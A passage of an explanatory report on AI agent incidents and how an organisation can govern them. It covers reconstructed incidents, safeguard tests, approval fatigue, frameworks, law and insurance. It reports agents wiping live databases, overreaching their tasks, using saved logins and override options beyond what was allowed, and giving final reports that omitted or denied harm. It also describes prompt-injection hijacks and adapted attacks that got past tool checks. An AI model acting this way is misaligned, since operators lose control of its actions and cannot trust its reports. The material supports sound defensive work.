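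These figures do not show that accidents are 31 times as likely as prompt injections, because the owner of a deleted database soon notices and may write about it, while a company whose assistant has leaked a file may never find out. The proportions also depend on what a catalogue includes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events, including some in which an AI system was the target or a person acted on its output. Of the 184 events in which real harm occurred, 87 (47%) were failures without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues warn that such counts are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

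Accidents therefore make up about half of the publicly known harm in one catalogue and most of it in the other. Security tests cover accidents much less. All 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a widely used benchmark, involve an attacker.

### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

An incident report usually names a cause, but a single incident cannot show whether the harm would have happened without that cause. Wang and colleagues' framework, ROGUE-AI, tests this by rebuilding each incident offline in two versions: one with the hazard named in the report, and a copy without it.

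In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agent's task is to repair a broken search during a code freeze. The app's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the copy, the tests use a temporary database and are harmless. For each model, the effect of the hazard is

effect = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

Pr means probability, and "do" means that the researchers added or removed the hazard themselves. This matters because companies with shared databases may also be careless in other ways, so researchers who simply compared real companies could attribute harm to the database when it had other causes. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 without one (0.2%), a difference of 17.7 percentage points.

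AI agents did most of the work of finding reports and building the tests, and a model from a different company reviewed each build. To decide whether harm had occurred, Wang and colleagues used ordinary code to check the files, database records and payments, rather than relying on the tested agents' own accounts. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

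Wang and colleagues built 108 tests from 96 incidents and ran five current models on them, usually three times per version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. This table shows the share of hazard sessions that ended in harm, for some of the main causes:

| Cause | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
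|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked authority | 29% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 43% |
| Wrong target | 18% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| Goal overreach | 27% | 27% | 45% | 21% | 28% |
| Disregard of instructions | 23% | 30% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt injection and similar | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| All 108 tests | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |

Unchecked authority means that an agent takes a major step that a human process would have limited or confirmed. A wrong target means that an agent acts on the wrong system, such as the live database instead of the test one. Goal overreach means that an agent exceeds the limits of its task to achieve its goal, as OpenAI's test agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

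In the Replit test, the five models wiped the records in about half of their combined sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 with the temporary one. But GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them, even in 60 extra sessions. This is consistent with its 0% rate of disregarding instructions, and suggests that a code freeze written in the prompt now works with some models.

The choice of model made little difference. Differences between the tests explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the models explained 2%. In 18 of the tests all five models caused harm, and in 51 none did. An insurer will therefore probably prevent more accidents by removing hazards from the agent's surroundings than by choosing among these five models. Newer models may still help. On 63 of the tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other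 five models.

Commercial products also did damage in at least one test. Some files on a Mac are stored only in Apple's iCloud, with an empty placeholder on the computer. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, running unattended, copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals in all six sessions of this test. They caused no harm in the other nine destructive-action tests.

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 tests. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 tests, or 53%. The 89% also includes 23 tests that only older or weaker models failed, and 16 that produced the harm only after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring missing details of the product.

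Twelve tests, including one version of the Terraform deletion, never reproduced the reported harm. In another version of the deletion, neither GPT-5.6-sol nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 did any damage. This does not show that either model would have left Grigorev's database intact, because a short test cannot recreate an evening of conversation and half-finished repairs. Incident reports often leave out what led up to the harmful step, so anyone rebuilding an incident has to guess. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions, the two versions gave the same result on whether the harm recurred for only six incidents.

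The agents also worked in simulated settings, and the incidents all came from public reports. The 18% to 33% range therefore doesn't measure how likely a company's agent is to cause harm on a given day. The comparison between the paired versions is much stronger evidence, because in nearly every pair the two versions differ only in the hazard.

### Warnings that help and warnings that don't

In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a tool returned text that revealed the hazard before the agent acted. In all 164, the agent acted without first identifying the hazard in its own text.

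Wang and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by changing one thing at a time. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 tests it had failed most often, so the rates below are much higher than the overall rates.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85–98% |
| A note of the same length that doesn't mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
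| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

The most effective note appeared after every tool output and, in the Replit test, stated that the tests would drop the live database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. Repeating the rule was much less effective, perhaps because an agent that doesn't connect running tests with changing the database has no reason to think it is breaking a code freeze.

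Some agents cause harm even when the hazard is clearly visible. This happened in 22 of the 49 sessions in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm, and no single change to the text reliably prevented it.

People can only warn about hazards they know about, and an insurer that knows its tests wipe the live database should fix the tests instead. The finding is more useful to companies that make tools, because a deletion program can check what it is about to delete and report this before it starts. The wording of a tool's messages matters too. Prisma, which makes database software, describes an agent that deleted 87 tables after a developer asked it to change one field, because a settings file pointed to the live database. Prisma explains that when its tool blocked such a command, the error message also named the option for overriding the block, and that agents tend to use that option.

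### Safeguards in the rebuilt incidents

About half of the tests also ran with safeguards taken from the incident reports or from the suppliers' fixes. For many of these, Wang and colleagues wrote an adapted version of the incident designed to get round the safeguard. The totals for all five models are:

| Safeguard | Harmful sessions, standard version | Harmful sessions, adapted version |
|---|---|---|
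| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as approved lists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

These totals combine incidents with and without attackers, and different safeguards faced different incidents, so small differences mean little. The checks on tools did much worse in the adapted versions. For example, one check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but did not scan attachments.

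GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in 94 of 234 sessions (40%) without a safeguard, but in only 7 of 27 (26%) with confirmation. The other four models completed a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without, so the effect on task completion seems to depend on how a model behaves when it has to wait or is refused. These comparisons are rough because the sessions with confirmation came from a smaller set of tests.

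The bigger problem with the confirmation result is that the simulated user approved only actions the task required and never got tired or distracted.

### Whether people approve carefully

Confirmation requests interrupt people so often that many stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. This alone does not prove carelessness, since an attentive user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad.

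In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one of a coding agent's ordinary requests for approval with a dangerous command partway through a session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action, caught 89%. The gap is very large, even considering that Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent run for longer and that paid testers may care less than people whose own files are at stake.

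People's own accounts also suggest that they often pay little attention to permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of software practitioners said they read these requests carefully, while 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so people may still pay attention to a few important requests.

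*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal that an agent deleted a file or read a password. Knowing the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which could otherwise have explained it because heavy users probably hear about more problems and approve more requests.

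Non-programmers had similar difficulties in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. When participants had to decide on every action, they approved 40% of those seven. When a model reviewed the actions first, it referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46%.

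A third group could set rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since people may welcome an action they didn't request, and most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. But excluding that call, the group that decided on every action still approved 32% of the excessive actions.

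In Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, real harm occurred in 8% of the events involving agents that needed approval and in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. This difference does not show that approval works, because hardly any of the events in the first group came from real attacks or accidents. Most were researchers' demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone.

People also cannot judge whether to approve an action if the request does not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, whatever the script contains. The insurer's system could instead display the question "Permanently delete 900 customer records from the live database?" Wang and colleagues'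 results suggest that stating the consequence helps models, but their study did not test whether it helps people.

### Limiting the cost of a mistake

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the login for live systems in an account the agent cannot use. The insurer's coding agent can work on a copy of the claims database filled with invented customers, and a separate program can apply approved changes to the real one. The agent should also not run in a browser where an employee is signed in to other systems. In a reconstruction of one incident, the agents used a saved login to enter a restricted area of a health statistics portal in 14 of 15 sessions.

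A gateway, which is a program outside the agent, can check each action against the insurer's rules. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built one on a separate machine, where the agent can neither read nor change the rules. In his tests, agents that still had their own built-in tools used those and never contacted the gateway, so the insurer would have to turn them off. The gateway also does not stop a destructive action that the user is allowed to take, so least privilege still matters.

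Spending caps limit payments in the same way. The claims assistant can pay at most £500 at a time, but if it misreads a policy and approves 400 claims overnight, it could pay out £200,000. A daily cap would limit the loss to £10,000 before the handlers arrive in the morning. Somebody has to raise the cap after a storm, when genuine claims increase.

Making actions reversible gives people time to notice and correct a mistake. The claims database can hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it, and the mail server can hold a letter to a thousand customers for an hour. Payments are harder to reverse, so a short delay before the money leaves is more useful than trying to recover it afterwards. The insurer also has to make sure that keeping deleted personal data for 30 days doesn't conflict with a customer's legal right to have it erased.

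Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. After his database was restored, Grigorev made backups that Terraform does not manage and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud. Every night, a program now restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He also took away the agent's permission to run Terraform commands, and now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. This is less convenient, but he probably changes his servers too rarely for that to matter much.

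With these limits in place, the insurer can save human approval for the few steps that need it:

| Action by the claims assistant | Can the insurer undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes | No approval |
| Hide a duplicate record | Yes, for 30 days | No approval for up to 20 a day |
| Pay up to £500 to the account on file | Only with difficulty | No approval within the daily cap |
| Pay into a new account | Only with difficulty | A handler confirms the account |
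| Erase records permanently | No | Not available to the assistant |

If this leaves a handler with five requests a day instead of three hundred, she has time to open the claim before she answers. The insurer can check whether she does by occasionally sending her a harmless test request that she should refuse.

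## Management decisions that leave weaknesses open

A manager at the insurer has to assign someone to set the daily payment cap, remove the assistant's permission to delete records, and check a year later that both limits are still in place. Otherwise, the limits depend on whoever installed the software. Paradox left an unused test account open on McHire for about six years. Deleting it would have taken a minute, but someone had to know that it existed and that removing it was their job.

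### Systems without a list or an owner

An inventory of AI systems records what each one is for, who is responsible for it, which supplier's model it uses, what it can read and do, and how to switch it off. The insurer's list would include the claims assistant. It would probably miss the summarising feature that the maker of its email program added in an update, and the chatbot that a handler in Leeds built on a public platform and shared with her colleagues. If that platform later reports a breach, the insurer can't tell whether its own customers are affected.

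The insurer should list the uses of its generative AI tools as well as the products, and ask somebody to confirm them every few months. In their literature review, *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, Schneider, Abraham and Meske (2024) argue that ordinary AI governance assumes a fixed model with a fixed purpose, whereas staff can change what a generative tool does by using it differently. For example, the insurer might approve a tool for drafting letters and class it as low risk, but claims handlers might later paste in medical reports and ask whether to reject the claim. The approval would then no longer describe what the tool does, even though the software hadn't changed. The review doesn't measure how often this happens, but the Australian infrastructure operators also found staff using approved tools in ways that nobody had assessed.

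Each AI system needs an owner, a named person who answers for it and has the authority to stop it. Without one, the head of claims may assume that the IT department is monitoring an AI assistant, while IT assumes that the supplier is. An alert about four hundred leaked files may then reach a claims handler who couldn't stop the assistant even if she believed the alert. A committee is a poor substitute for an owner because it is hard to reach outside working hours.

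### Launch before the security review

The head of claims had a reason to skip the access review, since the winter storms would not wait for it. Suppose that the review takes three weeks, during which the insurer pays its handlers £40,000 in overtime. There is a one in five chance that the assistant has a serious access flaw that the review would catch. If nobody fixes the flaw, there is a 5% chance that it leaks the claims database within a year, at a cost of £5 million. The review then prevents an expected loss of

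0.2 × 0.05 × £5 million = £50,000

(These figures are invented.) The review is only just worth its price. A manager who put the chance of a flaw at one in ten would conclude that it was not worth buying, and would not be obviously unreasonable.

The head of claims has an incentive to make an optimistic estimate, because the overtime comes out of her own budget while the whole company would pay for a leak. Somebody who does not report to her should make the decision. The insurer also has a better option than waiting, which is to let the assistant draft letters for the handlers during the storms, with no database login and no access to payments. This would save much of the overtime, and the security team could review the riskier connections in the meantime.

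### Supplier promises taken on trust

The insurer's purchasing team asks a supplier whether it keeps prompts secure. The supplier says yes, and the team files the answer. But the supplier could be honestly mistaken, because three of the providers in HD Moore's test with planted secrets had been breached without knowing it.

The insurer can check some of these promises itself. It can plant a few false passwords in its own prompts, as Moore did, and watch whether anyone tries them. It can ask which subcontractors handle its data and which product a security certificate covers, because suppliers often certify one service and sell several. In the contract, the insurer should seek a deadline for reporting breaches and a warning before the supplier changes the model. A small insurer may have no power to negotiate with a large model company, in which case its best protection is to send less data.

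Even a reliable supplier can suddenly withdraw its service. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. Italian companies whose staff relied on ChatGPT lost access through no fault of their own. An insurer that uses AI to process claims therefore needs enough staff who can still process them by hand, or a second model that it has already tested.

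### Security and governance teams that work apart

Many organisations ask one group to secure computer systems and another to judge whether a use of AI is fair, lawful and sensible. At the insurer, the governance committee approves the assistant believing that it can only read claims. Two months later, the head of claims asks IT to let the assistant clean up duplicate records, and IT gives it permission to delete them. Both groups follow their own procedures, but IT wrongly assumes that the committee has considered letting the assistant delete records.

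A draft announced in NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) recommends bringing together cybersecurity, privacy, supplier and AI risks and expressing them in financial and similar terms that executives can compare. (NIST now uses "super intelligence", or SI, even for ordinary generative models.) A shared list helps managers decide where to spend money, but it would not have stopped the IT department from granting the permission. To prevent that, the insurer needs a rule that nobody can widen the assistant's access without the owner's approval, and ideally an account system that enforces the rule.

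### No plan for an AI incident

An incident plan names the person who can stop the assistant, names a deputy, and explains how to stop it without also taking down the claims database. Without a plan, it may take hours to find someone who knows how. If the assistant starts sending letters to the wrong customers at 40 an hour on a Saturday morning, a five-hour delay means that 200 people receive a stranger's details.

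NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices under the headings prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Several would suit the insurer: a way to halt an agent quickly, a severity scale, rehearsals, and a channel for outsiders to report problems. The agencies also recommend collecting evidence and confirming that an agent's limits work before restarting it.

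They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Harm from a prompt injection falls outside the definition, because an attacker did instruct the agent. The distinction makes sense in a catalogue, but the insurer won't know at first whether a hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake caused the letters. Its plan should therefore begin with the same steps in both cases: stop the assistant, suspend its accounts, and save the prompts, tool requests and memory notes before anything overwrites them. The memory notes matter because a false one could restart the problem later.

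It is also unclear who is responsible for what when an incident involves several companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility between model developers, deployers and users among the matters that need more work. Until this is settled, the insurer has to set out each company's responsibilities in its contracts. This matters because, for example, the model supplier may hold the only full record of what the model received.

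Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to AI incidents of all kinds. They took 9,705 entries from three public databases, used a language model to extract the reported responses from one news article per entry, and sorted 6,893 entries into 32 types of response. An investigation was the most common type, appearing in 30–43% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Action by courts, police or regulators appeared in 34–45%, restrictions on the system or its use in 20–25%, and a denial or refusal to act in only 3–4%.

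Popchanovska and colleagues warn that most engineering fixes never reach the press. They also used the first linked article about each incident, and by then a company has often done little except announce an investigation, so the figures probably understate repairs and compensation. The figures cover reported responses but don't measure whether those responses worked. An insurer can use the 32 types as a checklist when it writes its plan, but not to decide which responses are best.

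### What large companies disclose

Outsiders can't see whether a company keeps an inventory or rehearses its plan, so researchers study what it publishes. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository. People then checked every classification. The researchers also invited companies to correct the record, and 16 responded.

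Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Only 15% of the top 100 acknowledged security weaknesses in AI systems, as did an estimated 2.4% of the top 1,000. The 2.4% estimate is based on very little evidence, because only one of the 100 companies randomly sampled from the other 900 mentioned the risk. Each sampled company represents nine, so the estimate is (15 + 9 × 1) ÷ 1,000.

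The study also found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported some measure against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any of them. Companies that did both rarely explained which measure addressed which risk.

*Whose Risks Count?* compares risk disclosures with events, using 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the US securities regulator, the SEC. These companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. For the 1,901 incidents where the researchers had a company's filings from both before and after, they checked whether either filing mentioned the type of risk involved.

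| Group of incidents | Share whose risk type the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| All 1,901 | 50% |
| System failures (errors, unreliability and security weaknesses), all years | 33% |
| System failures, 2016–19 | 61% |
| System failures, 2024–26 | 19% |

The last row can't be compared directly with the 15% in *Unmitigated?*, because the two studies count different things. The result looks encouraging, but a few very large technology companies account for most of the incidents, and they disclose more than others. In 2016–19, for example, all 36 disclosed system failures involved Tesla. An ordinary insurer resembles the companies that only deploy AI made by others. Those companies had disclosed the risk type before 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied the system.

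A match also doesn't show that a company foresaw an incident, because a company that lists many risks will match many incidents by chance. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 54% of system failures still matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 62% in the real data. Filings also changed little after incidents. Only 1% of incidents led a company to add something specific about what had happened.

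Disclosure can therefore show that a company, or at least its legal team, knows about a type of risk, but not whether anyone has limited the assistant's database account. A silent company may have excellent security and prefer not to discuss it, and Saeri and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate what companies do. Still, secrecy is a weak reason for saying nothing, because a company can admit that its AI systems have weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them.

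### What the main frameworks ask for

Organisations can follow several published frameworks for managing AI risk. The best known is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, which groups 72 subcategories of good practice under four functions. To follow it, the insurer would name the assistant's owner ("govern"), describe who uses the assistant and whom it could harm ("map"), test it ("measure"), and decide which problems to fix first ("manage"). NIST (2026) published a draft of version 2.0 for comment on 9 December.

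NIST added a generative AI profile in July 2024, with more than 200 suggested actions for 12 risks, including information security and reliance on outside components. Its separate cybersecurity profile for AI is still a draft, which NIST discussed in three online working sessions in April and May 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft adds AI considerations to the outcomes in NIST's existing, voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. The security team at an insurer that already uses that framework should therefore not need a second set of procedures.

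ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, which comprises the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits it uses to control its AI. Saeri and colleagues note that the standard requires a statement listing every control, with a written reason for including or excluding each one. An outside body can certify the organisation, normally for three years with yearly checks. The certificate covers how the insurer manages AI. The auditor checks whether the insurer tests its systems and keeps the records, but does not attack the claims assistant to see whether it leaks information.

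The UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, is closer to a security team's daily work. Its 13 voluntary principles cover AI systems from design to disposal, and include tracking components, securing the supply chain, testing before release and monitoring behaviour. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223.

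| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Evidence required | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, voluntary; draft of 2.0 open for comment | Assign responsibility, describe, test and treat risks | The organisation decides | No |
| NIST generative AI profile | Published 2024, voluntary | Choose from suggested actions | The organisation decides | No |
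| NIST cybersecurity profile for AI | Draft | Add AI to existing security work | The organisation decides | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023, voluntary | Run and improve a management system | A reasoned list of controls, audit records | Yes, for the management system |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Secure an AI system from design to disposal | Records such as inventories and test results | The code itself offers none |

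An insurer with one AI assistant and a small security team would probably benefit most from the UK code, because the team can turn the code's principles directly into tasks. ISO/IEC 42001 makes more sense if customers or business partners ask for a certificate.

### Duties that already bind

Voluntary frameworks add to laws that apply whether or not a system uses AI. Under UK data protection law, the insurer must protect personal data with appropriate security and report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An assistant that sends medical details to the wrong customer can trigger this reporting duty, just as a hacker can. If the insurer has a subsidiary in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the subsidiary to report major IT incidents and keep a register of its contracts with IT suppliers.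 A company listed in the US must report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, as Community Bank's parent did.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance. Security measures must address, where appropriate, poisoned training data, tampered model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These duties fall mainly on the company that provides the system. Saeri and colleagues note that the EU has deferred its rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to December 2027 or later.

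Even then, the claims assistant may fall outside the high-risk rules. In insurance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health cover, not systems that pay claims for burst pipes. An insurer that used AI to price life policies for customers in Ireland would be covered. The largest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, are for prohibited uses. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3%.

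One part already in force requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports do not go to customers, so the insurer still needs a contract clause requiring its supplier to notify it.

Regulators that inspect companies can ask for much more than the law requires companies to publish. The US bank regulator, the OCC (2026), gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI. Its headings include permitted uses, supplier risk, testing and independent internal audit. They are a good guide to what a financial regulator is likely to ask, although the framework does not apply to insurers.

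### Insurance for AI losses

The insurer's own insurance may not cover the assistant's mistakes. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for any use of AI in some of its policies for company directors and professional mistakes. By contrast, the cyber insurer Coalition added explicit cover for some AI-related security failures in 2024, and in 2025 Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs badly.

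Damage that an agent causes without an attacker is the most likely to be uninsured, because a cyber policy often pays only after a security failure or a data breach. If the assistant misreads a customer's policy and approves 400 claims, neither has happened. Before launch, the insurer should ask its broker whether its cyber policy covers that case and a leak through prompt injection, and get the answers in writing. The policy would at most pay for a loss, and a false statement about access controls on the application form could give the company that sold it a reason to refuse.

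### Whether governance reduces incidents

Most of the evidence that organisations with inventories, owners and reviews suffer fewer incidents is correlational. IBM's figures on missing access controls, for example, come only from organisations that had already had a breach, so they can't show whether organisations with those controls are breached less often. The British government reports that holders of Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic technical controls, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than organisations without the controls. But companies that get a certificate are probably more careful in other ways too, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of that extra care.

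A controlled trial could show whether good governance reduces breaches, but it would have to be large. If 4% of organisations suffered a breach of an AI system each year and good governance halved this, researchers would need about 1,100 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody appears to have run such a trial. *From Detection to Trust* proposes another governance framework for generative AI but, as is typical of the field, leaves it to future research to test whether the controls work.

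The objection to frameworks is that they produce documents instead of security. A busy manager can write a reason for each control in an afternoon without changing any permissions, and Paradox passed two demanding audits before researchers logged in with the password 123456. *Whose Risks Count?* cites some related evidence from research on American companies' cybersecurity disclosures. These were once a fair guide to later breaches, but became less reliable after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to list cyber risks whether or not they were exposed to them.

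Written reports can change a company's behaviour when outsiders read them and the facts are hard to misrepresent. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after the government required them to report emissions. These studies come much closer to showing an effect than a survey does, because they look at what happened when a rule changed. But injuries and emissions are easy to count, whereas a successful prompt injection may leave no sign, and a company that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report.

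Both sides of this argument suggest asking for evidence from tests that could fail, such as using one customer's login to request another customer's claim, or trying to restore last night's backup. A statement like "We review access regularly" doesn't provide such evidence. An insurer that has to choose between a longer policy document and two days of these tests should choose the tests, though it still needs a little paperwork to identify which systems to test.

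### From proposal to retirement

The insurer can tie each decision to a stage in the assistant's lifecycle, assign someone to make it, and specify what that person should review.

| Stage | Decision | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Does this task need AI, and what is the worst that one failure could do? | Head of claims, who becomes the owner | A one-page description and an entry in the inventory |
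| Supplier | Which data may leave the company? | Owner, with security and privacy staff | Contract, scope of certificates, names of subcontractors |
| Design | Which accounts, tools and limits does the assistant get? | Security team | A list of permissions, enforced outside the model |
| Launch | Full launch, partial launch or delay? | A senior manager outside the claims department | Results of the two-login test, planted instructions, and a rehearsal of switching it off |
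| Operation | Should it continue unchanged? | Owner, every three months | New uses, alerts, near misses, planted passwords |
| Change | Does a new model, tool or use need another review? | Security team | The launch tests, repeated |
| Incident | When to stop, and when to restart? | Owner stops it; owner and security team agree to restart | Saved logs, and proof that the limits work |
| Retirement | What to delete and what to keep? | Owner | Closed accounts, cancelled keys, the supplier's confirmation of deletion |

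A small tool that only rewrites public web pages can pass through most of these stages in an hour. The claims assistant will take longer, and the insurer should expect the senior manager to overrule the head of claims on a launch decision now and then. If that never happens, the senior manager is probably approving launches without reviewing them.

Retirement is the easiest stage to neglect because the assistant's replacement is already running and nobody is complaining. But the old assistant's mailbox, database login and payment key keep working until somebody cancels them, and it no longer has users who might notice an intruder. The insurer has no reason to leave this access active, even though it may have to keep some claims records for years. It should leave the assistant in the inventory until someone other than the owner has tried each old login and failed to get in.

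## Estimating the size of the risk

The insurer can't pay for every safeguard at once, so its managers need to know roughly how often each kind of harm happens and what it costs. The best-known published figures are OWASP's ranking, which now draws on thousands of recorded incidents, and IBM's average breach costs. Neither gives the chance that an organisation with an AI assistant will suffer a loss this year, but some of the figures are still useful for an estimate if the insurer knows what they measure.

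### OWASP's votes and incidents

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks to language-model applications by expert judgement alone. ReversingLabs reports that for the new edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for classifiers to assign them to a type of risk. OWASP gave the experts' votes three-quarters of the weight and the records one-quarter, because its leaders feared that one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of experts.

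The records counted as incidents include both product flaws and events that caused harm, so their total doesn't measure how many attacks or losses occurred. An entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a flaw in a product, whether or not anyone ever exploited it. The flaw counts once even if attackers use it against a thousand companies. An entry in a harm database describes something that went wrong, and is often there because a journalist wrote about it.

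Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked fairly similarly in the expert vote and the incident record, and came second and third in the final list. The rankings differed most for prompt injection and misinformation (wrong output that looks credible). Experts voted prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. After weighting, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh.

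### Why so few prompt injections are on record

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count is a result of good defences, and an organisation that relaxed them would soon suffer. This is plausible for the big suppliers, but attack success rates in FrontierBreach ran from 2.4% to 91.4%, so some organisations must be using models that resist injection badly. The same reasoning would also predict fewer recorded data leaks than the experts expected, because security teams work hard to prevent those too, but leaks appear in the record about as often as expected.

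Good defences are only one possible reason for a low count. Roughly,

recorded cases = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share published × share labelled correctly

OWASP's explanation concerns the success rate, but a low value for any of the other four factors would have the same effect. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 injections succeed, victims notice 20% of them, 10% of those become public, and classifiers recognise half of the public cases. The record then contains 10 injections. If 1,000 wrong answers do harm and the corresponding shares are 50%, 20% and 90%, the record contains 90 wrong answers. Wrong answers would then look nine times as common as injections, even though the two were equally frequent.

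There is direct evidence that some injections never become public records. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three companies' coding agents by hiding instructions in text on GitHub, and stole keys each time. Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's GitHub $500, and Google an undisclosed sum. None published an advisory or requested a CVE number, the identifier that vulnerability databases use, although Anthropic had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Some injections, such as EchoLeak, do get CVE numbers.

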